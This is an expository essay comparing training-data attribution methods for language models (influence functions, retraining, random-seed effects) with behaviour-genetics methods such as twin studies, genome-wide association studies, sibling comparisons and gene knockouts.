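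*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on models learning arithmetic from scratch. MAGIC follows the optimiser's steps exactly, so it avoids the mismatch that Deng and colleagues corrected. Half the training data was web text, and the rest was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", descriptions in words, and code. The researchers trained the models on problems that require multiplying and then adding, and tested them on 200 problems that require adding and then multiplying.

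The calculation failed over a full run of 30,518 steps. In unrolling, an earlier effect shrinks at each later step if the loss curves upwards and grows if it curves downwards, which can happen in a neural network. In this run, the calculated effects grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the program worked backwards. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent.

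Limiting this growth made all the scores finite but not accurate. Their linear datamodeling scores, which compare predictions with the results of retraining, were 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers scored only 100 training steps from a saved checkpoint of a larger model, the datamodeling scores were between 0.86 and 0.99. On the smaller model, 400-step windows scored −0.08, but those windows also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only reason for the low score. An exact derivative describes the effect of a very small change to the data. Over thousands of steps, removing real examples can send training down a different path that the derivative does not describe.

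Accurate scores from one run were also almost useless for predicting scores in another. When the researchers scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rank correlations between runs were only −0.01 to 0.09. The differences between formats did recur across runs. Worked examples and single facts made up between 2.1 and 2.6 times their usual share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. Someone could therefore use these scores to identify the formats the model was most sensitive to, but using them to choose individual blocks to delete before a new run would be little better than choosing at random.

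Deleting whole formats gave a clearer result. The model solved none of the 200 problems when trained without worked examples, compared with 148 after deleting the same amount of data at random. It solved 126 without single facts and 139 without code, averaged over three seeds. Worked examples share the test's layout, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to format its answers.

Earlier training also affected how much models learned from the arithmetic data. In a separate comparison, a model first trained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems after a fixed amount of arithmetic training, while a model first trained on web text solved 26 after the same amount. An attribution method that examined only the arithmetic phase would miss the code's contribution to this difference.

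### Attributing a spread of outcomes

If the same data can produce different models, the effect of a document is a change in how likely each outcome is. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define influence in this way. Let $P_{\mathcal{D}}$ be the distribution of a behaviour over all the random seeds when the training set is $\mathcal{D}$. The influence of an example $z$ is

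$$\Delta\left(P_{\mathcal{D}},\; P_{\mathcal{D} \setminus z}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{D} \setminus z$ is the training set without $z$ and $\Delta$ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. Comparing their averages gives the removal effect defined at the start. An investigator can instead compare their variances, or use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

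The anchor in the two-parameter model shows why the choice matters. If the starts $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are equally likely, half the runs without the anchor give $a = 0.5$ and half give $a = 1.5$, while every run with it gives $a = 1$. The anchor removes all the variation in $a$ but leaves its average at 1.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case when they fitted a curve to a small set of points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average much less but made predictions vary far more between runs. They also used influence functions to find images of handwritten digits whose removal should make a network's output more consistent, and retraining confirmed that it did.

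Their framework also suggests that the poor correlations in Bae and colleagues' first column don't necessarily mean the methods are bad. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution, whereas a new seed can change the result a lot. The change seen after a single retraining may therefore be mostly chance, which even a good method would predict badly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that influence functions can approximate the change in distribution without a unique minimum, provided that training runs long enough to settle at a minimum and meets some other conditions. Few language models are trained for that long. The estimate is also still a slope, so it can miss an effect like the anchor's. Every run still reaches $a = 1$ when the anchor has slightly less weight, and the results spread out only when it is removed completely.

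Suppose a developer trains ten models with a document suspected of causing a behaviour and ten without it. The behaviour appears in seven of the first ten and four of the second. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of 21, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −12 to 72. If the document made no difference and each run had an even chance of showing the behaviour, two sets of ten would still differ by three or more runs about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 40%, the developer would need about 40 runs of each kind.

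Even if the developer knew that the true rates were 70% with the document and 40% without it, they could not tell whether the document caused the behaviour in one particular model. If every seed were run twice, once with the document and once without, at most 40% of seeds would show the behaviour both times, leaving 30% where the document made the difference. At least 10% would show it both times, leaving at most 60% where the document made the difference. So among models that show the behaviour after training on the document, the document made the difference in between 43% and 86%. Narrowing this range for one model requires repeating its own run with the same seed but without the document.

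### Which behaviours differ between seeds

How much random seeds, data order and later training matter depends on the behaviour. *PolyPythias* (2025) released ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained models of three architectures with six seeds each. From step 80 onwards, the models' log-probabilities for words had correlations of at least 0.93 with one another, even between architectures.

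However, two models' log-probabilities can correlate almost perfectly even when the models disagree, for example when one is much more confident than the other but ranks words in the same order. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore compared the full probability distributions of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Runs with different seeds became more alike until about step 256, while they learned how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though every run was still improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Runs agreed most on common words and function words such as "the", and least on rare words, nouns, verbs and adjectives. If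 facts and attitudes depend mostly on the words where runs agreed least, they may vary more between runs than grammar does.

Some abilities appear in one training run and not in another. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that performed well and one that performed badly. The average across both clusters may not match any actual model, so an investigator should plot the individual runs before calculating an effect.

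The effect of added data can also change sign between runs. Several teams have trained language models on artificial strings of matched brackets before ordinary text. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), the brackets made learning more efficient in some runs of a small model and less efficient in others with the same set-up. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found a steadier benefit, averaging 1.7 to 1.9 points across three seeds, and the direction of the effect in each task category was the same for every seed. But the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a study with only one seed could have reported that the brackets helped grammar or that they harmed it.

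Random seeds also affect some results of post-training more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes models trained to reason in Greek. Across three seeds, the reasoning stayed entirely in Greek and averaged between 132 and 152 words, but accuracy varied so much that the researchers had to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down. They estimate that they would need about 11 seeds per version to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. Fine-tuning a small model 40 times is feasible, but pretraining 40 copies of one of Tice and colleagues' models would take about 800,000 processor hours.

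## How geneticists link genes to behaviour

Behaviour geneticists study how differences in DNA contribute to differences in behaviour. More than 99% of the DNA sequence is the same in everyone, and many of the differences, known as variants, are in single letters. A child inherits one copy of almost every gene from each parent, and chance determines which of a parent's two copies the child gets. Some of the methods below estimate how much genetic differences contribute to differences in behaviour across a population, without identifying specific genes. Others test what a particular gene does but reveal little about why people differ.

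### Heritability and twin studies

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a population, that goes with genetic differences. In the simplest version, the variance of the trait, $V_P$, is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part:

$$V_P = V_G + V_E \qquad\qquad h^2 = \frac{V_G}{V_P}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* calls this broad-sense heritability. Narrow-sense heritability counts only additive effects, where each copy of a variant adds the same amount regardless of the person's other variants. Fuller equations add terms for interactions and for the tendency of certain genotypes to occur in certain environments.

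Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that comes from genetic differences, so it can change even if nobody's genes do. If genetic differences contribute 8 units of variance and environmental differences contribute 2, heritability is 80%. If environments become more unequal and contribute 8 units, heritability falls to 50%. A trait can also depend on genes and still have low heritability. People need genes to grow ten fingers, but most people with fewer have lost some in accidents, so the number of fingers has low heritability.

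Twins provide the classic estimate. Identical twins share essentially all their DNA and fraternal twins share about half of what varies. Let $A$ be the additive genetic share of the variance, $C$ the share due to the environment that twins have in common, and $E$ everything else. The correlations between twins are then

$$r_{MZ} = A + C \qquad\qquad r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C$$

for identical (MZ) and fraternal (DZ) pairs. Subtracting one from the other gives $A = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ})$. In the encyclopedia's example, heights correlate at 0.95 in identical twins and 0.55 in fraternal twins, so $A = 2 \times 0.40 = 0.80$. That leaves 0.15 for the shared environment and 0.05 for the rest.

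The calculation assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins', and it doubles any error in that assumption. If more similar treatment raises the identical twins' correlation by 0.05, the estimated heritability rises by 0.10. Dolan (2026), in *Genes may explain about a third of earnings differences*, reports a possible example of this error from a study of 44,500 American twin pairs. Genetic factors seemed to account for nearly a third of the variation in earnings, but same-sex twins often work for the same company, which may have inflated the estimate. But twins may choose the same employer because they inherited similar talents, in which case the shared employer is one way genes affect earnings. Twin correlations alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

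Similarity between partners causes an error in the other direction. If people tend to marry others with similar traits, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, which raises their correlation and lowers the estimate of $A$.

### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies do not identify genes, so from the 1990s many researchers looked for them by picking a gene with a plausible role in a trait and comparing its variants in people with and without the trait. Depression looked like a good subject. A meta-analysis of five twin studies, cited in *Epigenetic Modifications of Major Depressive Disorder*, had estimated its heritability at 37%, and common antidepressants act on the serotonin transporter, a protein whose gene was known.

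By 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. Of the 26 covered by meta-analyses, seven had a statistically significant result. One of the seven was the serotonin transporter gene. However, a meta-analysis of 39 studies found that its suspect variant raised the odds of depression by only 9%, and other meta-analyses found no significant effect.

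Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues then tested the 18 most studied candidate genes for depression in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019). They registered their analyses in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They tried several definitions of depression and also checked whether variants in these genes mattered only for people who had suffered abuse or poverty. They found no clear evidence that any of the variants were linked to depression, either in general or among those people. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

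A large literature could be wrong because its studies were too small. Suppose a variant accounts for 0.02% of the variation in a trait, which later surveys found to be typical for behaviour. At the usual 5% threshold, a study of 1,000 people would give a positive result about 7% of the time, compared with 5% for a variant with no effect. A positive result is therefore almost no evidence of a real effect. Researchers could also choose among many outcomes and subgroups, and journals preferred positive findings.

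Border's results are evidence against common variants in these genes having large effects on depression. They do not rule out that serotonin plays a role in depression or that depression is heritable. In the University of Colorado's *Do depression genes exist* (2019), Keller says that depression is heritable, but through a great many variants that each have a tiny effect.

### Genome-wide association studies

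A genome-wide association study (GWAS) dispenses with the guess and tests variants across the whole genome. For each variant $j$, researchers fit a regression

$$y_i = \mu + \beta_j\, g_{ij} + \text{covariates} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is person $i$'s trait and $g_{ij}$ is 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies that the person carries. With roughly a million independent tests, the usual 5% threshold would produce 50,000 false positives, so researchers require a $p$-value below $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is 5% divided by a million.

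A variant with frequency $q$ that shifts a trait by $\beta$ standard deviations per copy accounts for $2q(1-q)\beta^2$ of the trait's variance. If half of all chromosomes carry the variant and each copy shifts the trait by 0.02 standard deviations, the variant accounts for 0.02% of the variance. A study needs about 200,000 people to have an 80% chance of finding it at the strict threshold.

In 2015 Christopher Chabris and colleagues proposed a "fourth law" of behaviour genetics, that a typical behavioural trait is associated with very many genetic variants, each accounting for a very small part of the variation. Larger studies have since supported it. *Genes matter for personality, but they don't determine it* (Pedro, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that combined 46 groups of participants, with between 600,000 and 1.1 million people for each of five personality traits. The study found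 1,260 associated variants, 824 of them new, all with tiny effects. Common variants together account for about 10% of the variation in a typical personality trait, according to *Personality Genomics*.

One explanation for such large numbers is the omnigenic model, which Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed in 2017. They suggest that a few "core" genes affect a trait directly, and that almost any other gene active in the relevant cells slightly affects the core genes, because genes regulate one another so extensively. Most of the heritability would then come from genes with no specific connection to the trait. Naomi Wray and colleagues replied that a common disease may not have a small set of core genes. On either view, a variant can affect a behaviour without helping much to explain how the behaviour works.

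An association also does not identify the variant responsible. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. A variant that does not affect a trait will therefore be associated with it if it is usually inherited with one that does. Even after finding the right variant, geneticists can link it to the wrong gene. The best-known common variants associated with body weight lie inside the gene *FTO*, but experiments suggest that they act at least partly by regulating two other genes some distance away.

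Population structure is a more serious problem for behaviour. In the standard example, a genetic survey of chopstick use in a mixed city would find "chopstick genes", because some variants are more common among people whose families come from East Asia, who are also more likely to use chopsticks for cultural reasons. Researchers adjust for broad patterns of ancestry, but finer patterns can remain, for instance when better-educated people move to particular regions.

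Parents create a third kind of misleading association. A variant that makes parents more likely to read to their children could be associated with the children's education even if it did nothing in the children themselves. Some studies therefore look at the variants that parents did not pass on, which can affect a child only through the environment. Augustine Kong and colleagues found in Iceland in 2018 that these untransmitted variants predicted education about 30% as strongly as the transmitted ones.

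All these errors carry over into polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants, weighted by their estimated effects:

$$S_i = \sum_j \hat\beta_j\, g_{ij}$$

A polygenic score can predict a trait even if none of its weights is a causal effect, and scores usually predict less well outside the population surveyed. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer says a properly controlled score explains 5% of the variation in IQ "on a good day". He notes that parents' IQs predict far more.

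### Comparing siblings

Comparing siblings avoids much of this confounding. Which of the parents' variants each child inherits is random, so conception resembles a randomised experiment. If one sibling has two copies of a variant and the other has one, the family average is 1.5 and the siblings differ from it by +0.5 and −0.5. Researchers test whether these differences correlate with differences in the trait. Ancestry and parents' behaviour largely cancel out because siblings share them.

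*Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) did this with 178,076 people from 77,832 groups of siblings and compared the results with those of an ordinary analysis of the same people. The last two columns give the heritability due to common variants under each design.

| Trait | Fall in variants' estimated effects (95% interval) | Heritability, ordinary analysis | Heritability, within families |
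|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 50% (18–82%) | – | – |
| Years of education | 47% (41–52%) | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Cognitive ability | 22% (6–37%) | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Ever smoked | 19% (9–30%) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Height | 10% (8–12%) | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The heritability of education falls by more than its variants' effects do because heritability depends on the square of the effects, and 0.53 squared is 0.28. For most of the other traits, including body mass and blood pressure, the two designs gave similar results, so the falls in the table are not just a by-product of comparing siblings.

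The falls could come from population structure, parental environment or similarity between partners, and this comparison does not separate them. Partner similarity matters because when tall people marry each other, their children inherit height variants from both parents. The estimated effect of each variant then includes part of the effects of the others.

Ordinary GWAS estimates can also rank variants wrongly. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* used data from 39,614 people with a genotyped sibling or parent. It estimated that variants' direct effects correlate with their ordinary GWAS effects at 0.74 for education and 0.49 for cognitive ability.

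Sibling comparisons have limits too. Siblings share longer stretches of DNA than strangers do, so comparing them is worse at separating one variant from its neighbours. Siblings also influence each other. *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis* explains that weights from an ordinary GWAS already include parental effects, so using them to compare siblings' polygenic scores does not correct that error.

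### The missing heritability dispute

Estimates of heritability from DNA are usually much lower than estimates from twins. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* gives estimates of 6% from DNA and 58% from twins for behavioural problems, and 45% and 70–80% for height. Geneticists call the gap missing heritability. Either twin studies overestimate heritability, or DNA surveys miss some genetic effects, most obviously those of variants too rare for the usual tests to cover.

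The largest attempt to settle this is *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared online in November 2025. It estimated the heritability of 34 traits from the whole genomes of 347,630 unrelated British people, by measuring how closely genetic similarity between them matched similarity in each trait. It also estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same project. On average, the whole-genome estimate was 88% of the estimate from relatives, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare variants 20. For a short test of fluid intelligence, the whole-genome estimate was 33% and the estimate from relatives was 41%. For neuroticism, they were 19% and 21%.

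Scott Alexander describes in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* how both sides celebrated the result. Those who think genes matter most were pleased that the missing variants had been found. Their opponents were pleased that the heritability estimate from relatives, which the estimate from genomes nearly matched, was far below the usual twin estimates.

Sasha Gusev made the opponents' case in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, by averaging results across traits for each method:

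| Method | Average heritability | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical and fraternal twins | 50–60% | More similar treatment of identical twins, interactions between genes |
| Close and distant relatives | 41–42% | Closer relatives also share more of their environment |
| Whole genomes of unrelated people | About 30% | Population structure, parental environment |
| Siblings who happen to share more or less DNA | About 30% | Siblings' influence on each other, interactions |
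| People compared after accounting for their parents' DNA | About 30% | Few families have the necessary data |

Three methods with different weaknesses gave nearly the same result, which is good evidence that twin estimates are too high on average. But the studies covered different traits, many of them physical, in different countries, and Gusev took the twin figures from other people's published work. The average is therefore weak evidence about any one behaviour.

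Intelligence is the most disputed case. Alexander reports the argument that the British test was short and unreliable, and that correcting for this would raise the heritability estimate to about 55%. The correction is reasonable, but it cannot explain why estimates for blood measurements were also well below those from twin studies. The whole-genome figures for intelligence and education may still be too high. Wainschtein and colleagues had to adjust both for birthplace, and nobody knows whether they adjusted enough. For education, Gusev cites a study of about 80,000 sibling pairs that found a heritability of 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 25%.

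A third position is that both kinds of estimate are roughly right but measure different things. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* points out that body mass index has a heritability of about 70% in twins and 30% from whole genomes, and suggests that non-additive effects account for much of the gap. Identical twins share every combination of variants, while fraternal twins share few of them. If interactions between pairs of variants accounted for 20% of the variance, identical twins would share all of it and fraternal twins about a quarter. The twin formula would count this 20% as $2(0.20 - 0.05)$, or 30%. Gusev accepts that interactions may matter for body mass, because the sibling method, which picks them up, also gives high figures for that trait, but he sees little sign of them in the average trait.

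The dispute continued in late 2026. In October, *Nature Human Behaviour* published heritability estimates by Loïc Yengo and colleagues for 14 traits, based on 500,000 sibling pairs. Turkheimer (2026), in *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability*, concludes that behaviour is about half as heritable as twin studies implied, but complains that one "personality" trait was measured by a single question about talking or listening. The study left out education and cognitive ability, so it could not settle the hardest cases. Joseph (2026), in *It's Time to Abandon the Classical Twin Method*, argues that researchers should stop using the twin method to study behaviour. Few geneticists go that far, and the evidence supports lowering heritability estimates rather than discarding them.

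### Lewontin's argument

Even a perfect estimate of heritability might not answer the question that people usually have in mind. In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that analysing variance is not the same as analysing causes. Suppose two types of plant grow to these heights in two kinds of soil:

| | Soil 1 | Soil 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| Type B | 20 cm | 10 cm |

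Three fields each have equal numbers of both types of plant. If all the plants in a field grow in soil 1, heritability is 100%. If a tenth of each type grows in soil 2 and the rest in soil 1, the average heights are 11 cm and 19 cm, and heritability is 64%. If half of each type grows in each soil, both types average 15 cm and heritability is zero. The plants respond to soil in the same way in all three fields. Heritability therefore depends on how common each environment is, and can't be used to predict the effect of a new environment.

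Heritability cannot be used to divide an individual's trait into a part due to genes and a part due to environment. A plant needs both genes and soil to grow, so no part of its height is due to either one alone, just as no part of a rectangle's area is due to its width alone.

The philosopher Neven Sesardic has given the fullest reply. He accepts that heritability does not divide an individual's trait into genetic and environmental shares, but argues that it can still explain why the members of an actual population differ. Crossed responses like those in the table are also extreme cases. Where interactions are small, the shares change less from one mixture of environments to another. A mostly additive model fitted Wainschtein and colleagues' data from relatives well. Sibling studies offer another reply, which was not available in 1974. Conception randomises which variants siblings inherit,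 so these studies can estimate the average causal effect of inheriting one variant rather than another.

These replies succeed against the strongest reading of Lewontin, on which heritability has no causal meaning. Much of his argument survives, because the effect is still an average over the environments people now live in, and measuring it does not show how genes lead to the behaviour. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that keeps red-haired children out of school. Genes for red hair would cause illiteracy there, even in comparisons between siblings, and the heritability of reading would rise, but the remedy would be to let red-haired children attend school. Turkheimer calls the lack of knowledge about how genes lead to behaviour the "mechanism gap", and thinks it matters more than the exact size of any heritability.

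### Disabling a gene

In animals, researchers can study a mechanism directly by changing a gene. A knockout removes a gene's function, while a knockdown reduces its activity. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, has made knockouts possible in many more species. Because the researchers make the change themselves, ancestry and parental environment are much less likely to explain the result.

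The result can still be hard to interpret, as it was for prairie voles, which, unlike most mammals, form lasting bonds with a mate. Earlier work, reviewed in *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, had found that infusing the hormone oxytocin into a female's brain made her prefer a partner to a stranger, and that a drug blocking oxytocin prevented this. The oxytocin receptor, the protein through which the hormone mainly acts, therefore seemed essential for bonding.

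In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used CRISPR to produce three lines of voles, each with a different mutation that disabled the oxytocin receptor gene. Using a radioactive marker that binds to the receptor, they confirmed that none of the lines had working receptors. They housed each vole with a mate for a week, then let it choose between that mate and a stranger. In all three lines, both males and females spent more time huddling with their mates than with strangers, much as normal voles did.

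Mothers without the receptor had fewer litters survive to weaning, and their pups weighed less. Some pups did survive, whereas mouse mothers with the same knockout can't release milk and all their pups die, so the effect of losing a gene depends on the rest of the animal's biology.

Berendzen and colleagues offer several explanations for the conflict with the drug studies. The drugs may also have acted on other receptors. Oxytocin can also work through a receptor for vasopressin, a related hormone, so either receptor may be enough. Or the voles may have compensated during development, because they had lacked the receptor since conception. The researchers checked for one form of compensation and found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, but they could not rule out other forms.

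*Limbic oxytocin receptor expression alters molecular signaling and social avoidance behavior* reports that a knockdown reducing the receptor by up to 40% in certain brain regions made female voles avoid others, which makes an effect on adult behaviour more plausible. The test measured social avoidance rather than pair bonding, so the result does not contradict the pair-bonding finding. Disabling the receptor only in adult voles and then testing their bonds would better separate compensation from the other explanations.

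The vole experiment shows that voles can bond without the receptor, but the receptor may still play a part in the bonds of normal voles. If an animal does stop bonding after a knockout, the gene may be necessary for something more basic than bonding, such as smell. Neither result would show that natural variants of the gene explain why some animals bond more strongly than others.

### Developmental chance

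Animals with the same genes and nearly the same surroundings still behave differently. In 2013, Julia Freund and colleagues put 40 genetically identical mice in one large enclosure and tracked them for three months. Some explored far more widely than others, and the differences grew with time. The mice could have had different experiences in the enclosure, which may have amplified small early differences.

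In experiments with the Amazon molly, a fish that produces clones of itself, experience is less likely to explain differences in behaviour. David Bierbach and colleagues reported in 2017 that mollies raised alone from birth in near-identical tanks still differed consistently in how they behaved. Later tracking showed differences in activity on the first day of life.

In 2020, Gerit Linneweber and colleagues reported a physical source of behavioural differences between fruit flies with the same genes. Certain visual neurons connect slightly differently on the left and right sides of the brain, and the amount of asymmetry varies by chance from fly to fly. Flies with more asymmetrical wiring walked straighter towards a visible object. Breeding from flies with extreme behaviour did not pass that behaviour on to their offspring.

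In the twin formula, $E$ includes this kind of chance, measurement error, and experiences that only one twin has. People often call $E$ the "non-shared environment", but part of it may have no cause outside the body that anyone could find or change.

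## How training attribution compares with genetic attribution

Biologists often study an animal's behaviour by asking Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it is for, and how it evolved. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) apply all four to machines, and training data comes up under two of them. It is part of development because engineers shape a system by choosing what to train it on, and part of evolution because companies that share datasets pass behaviour from one system to another. Rahwan and colleagues ask whether the data, the algorithm or a combination of the two is responsible for a given behaviour, and expect the four questions to give complementary answers. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) later suggested Tinbergen's questions to researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks.

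Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020), in *From genotypes to organisms*, compare organisms with neural networks. Nobody can work out what a large network will do from the values of its parameters, and engineers mostly study the process that set those values. Manrubia and colleagues suggest that biologists might likewise learn how organisms respond to genetic change by studying how evolution shaped them. In this comparison, parameters correspond to genes and gradient descent corresponds to evolution. Training data would then correspond to the environment where natural selection took place, although the paper does not include this parallel.

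A third comparison is with the growth of an embryo. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) treats pieces of text as cells. The researchers measured how strongly each of a small model's 16 attention heads promoted or suppressed the next token in each piece, much as biologists measure which genes are active in a cell. Biologists infer that genes active in the same conditions work together. The researchers applied the same reasoning to the heads and found a previously unnoticed structure that deals with spaces and line breaks.

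These papers compare what the two fields study rather than their methods for finding causes. The parallels between methods have to be inferred from how the methods work, and some are much stronger than others.

### Surveys of people and surveys of models

The closest match is between genome-wide association studies (GWAS) and datamodels. Both relate an outcome to what each person carries or each model trained on, and both can use the same equation,

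$$y_i = \mu + \sum_j \beta_j\, g_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $g_{ij}$ counts the copies of variant $j$ that person $i$ carries, or is 1 if model $i$ trained on document $j$ and 0 if it did not. Each trained model plays the part of a person, and each document plays the part of a variant.

The main difference is that researchers can choose which training documents to combine, whereas neighbouring genetic variants tend to be inherited together. Researchers who build datamodels draw random subsets of the training data, so the presence of one document is almost unrelated to the presence of another. When nobody randomises the documents, they also tend to occur together, because a web crawl that collects one page of a site usually collects many of the others. Anyone who compared existing models from different companies would therefore have the same difficulty as geneticists in separating the effects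 of things that occur together.

Suppose that documents A and B each appear in half of all training sets, and that 90% of training sets contain both or neither. Their correlation is 0.8. If B adds 20 points to the rate of a behaviour and A adds nothing, a survey that tests one document at a time will credit A with $0.8 \times 20 = 16$ points. Inverting the table of correlations recovers the true effects:

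$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 16 \\ 20 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

Inverting the table is easy for two documents but a serious obstacle for the human genome. *Training Flexible Models of Genetic Variant Effects from Functional Annotations* (Amin, Potapczynski and Wilson, 2025) explains that earlier researchers had to use small models and summary statistics because the matrices are so large. If two documents or two variants always appear together, the table has no inverse, and more computing will not separate their effects. Geneticists then need people who carry one variant without the other, whereas a developer can train a model on one of the documents alone.

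Influence functions also require the inverse of a large matrix, the Hessian. In a linear regression on genetic variants with squared-error loss, the Hessian describes how the variants vary together, so training attribution and genetic attribution use similar mathematics. However, the regression's parameters are the variants' effects and its training examples are people, so an influence function applied to a GWAS would estimate how the results would change if one participant were removed, rather than the effect of a variant.

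A variant's effect is an average over everyone in the survey, whatever their other variants and circumstances, while an influence score usually describes one trained model. A GWAS cannot detect the effect of a variant that everyone carries, because there are no non-carriers to compare them with. A passage that every developer uses can still have a high influence score, because the formula estimates what a change to the training data would do without anyone having to make it, though this estimate can be wrong.

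Adding up influence scores to predict the effect of a group assumes, as a polygenic score does, that each item contributes the same amount whatever else is present. Either sum can predict well even if it is wrong about causes, as Murata and colleagues' results with near-duplicate sources show.

### Knockouts and retraining

A retraining test resembles a gene knockout made at conception. In both, researchers remove one thing, let development proceed without it, and compare the result with a control. A finding of no effect is ambiguous in both. Voles without the oxytocin receptor still bonded, possibly because something else took over its role, and a model may likewise keep a behaviour because other documents also produce it.

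Redundant documents can act as backups for each other, and deleting one can strengthen the effect of another even though the remaining document is unchanged. A document teaches a model little if the model already predicts its content confidently, so the second of two documents that state a fact has a stronger effect when the first is missing.

Manrubia and colleagues describe an experiment on bacteria that resembles retraining more closely than the vole example does. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* tends to evolve a particular adaptation by one of three genetic routes. When researchers blocked all three by knocking out genes, the bacteria evolved the same adaptation through other mutations, which had been possible before but rarely became established. Retraining a model without some of its training text may likewise produce the old behaviour, because the search for good parameters starts again and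 can reach that behaviour through other text.

The comparison between training data and genes is weakest in scale. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and disabling one can be fatal. A pretraining corpus has hundreds of millions of documents or more, and deleting one usually has no measurable effect. Retraining without one document is closer to changing a single letter of DNA than to disabling a gene, which is why most informative retraining tests remove a large group of documents.

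### Random seeds and developmental chance

Models trained on the same data with different seeds behave differently, much as cloned fish do. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on one dataset had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

Differences that arise in one stage of training can also stay hidden until a later stage. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 copies of a small model on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text identified cities by number, so their locations had to be inferred from the statements. All the copies finished pretraining with nearly the same loss. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between pairs of cities, using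 questions whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On test questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across the copies.

The cause was each copy's internal map of the cities. Yang and Park trained two of the worst copies, before and during fine-tuning, to imitate a good copy's activations, and the two copies' accuracy rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate the good copy's outputs made no difference. In Pythia-160M, a real language model, the same procedure raised accuracy on two-step questions from 26% to 40%. Biologists have rarely traced developmental chance to a physical difference in this way. The asymmetrical wiring of fruit flies is one of the few cases.

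"Seed" covers both a run's random starting parameters and the order of its data, which a biologist would treat separately. The starting parameters resemble chance events early in development, while the data order resembles the order of an animal's experiences. Yang and Park combined the starting parameters from each of ten runs with the data order from every run. A run's original score barely correlated with how its starting parameters did with other data orders (−0.12) or how its data order did with other starting parameters (0.02). Good results came from particular combinations, so they can't be explained by the starting parameters or the data order alone.

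Models trained with different seeds differ in some ways, but Wang and colleagues found much the same overall structure in four such models, just as members of a species share a body plan.

### What developers can do that geneticists cannot

A developer can keep a complete record of training and rerun it with one change, even using the same random seed, but geneticists cannot rerun a person's development. Researchers can sometimes test a variant by changing an animal's genome, but *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* (2025) notes that doing this to people would be infeasible and unethical, so human geneticists rely on statistical associations between variants and traits.

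Geneticists partly make up for their limited control with large samples. Conception shuffles the parents' genetic variants at random, and Howe and colleagues could draw on about 178,000 siblings, whereas Tice and colleagues could afford only one pretraining run for each version of their model. Ideally, researchers would have both control and large samples, but at present they have both only for small models and short fine-tuning runs.

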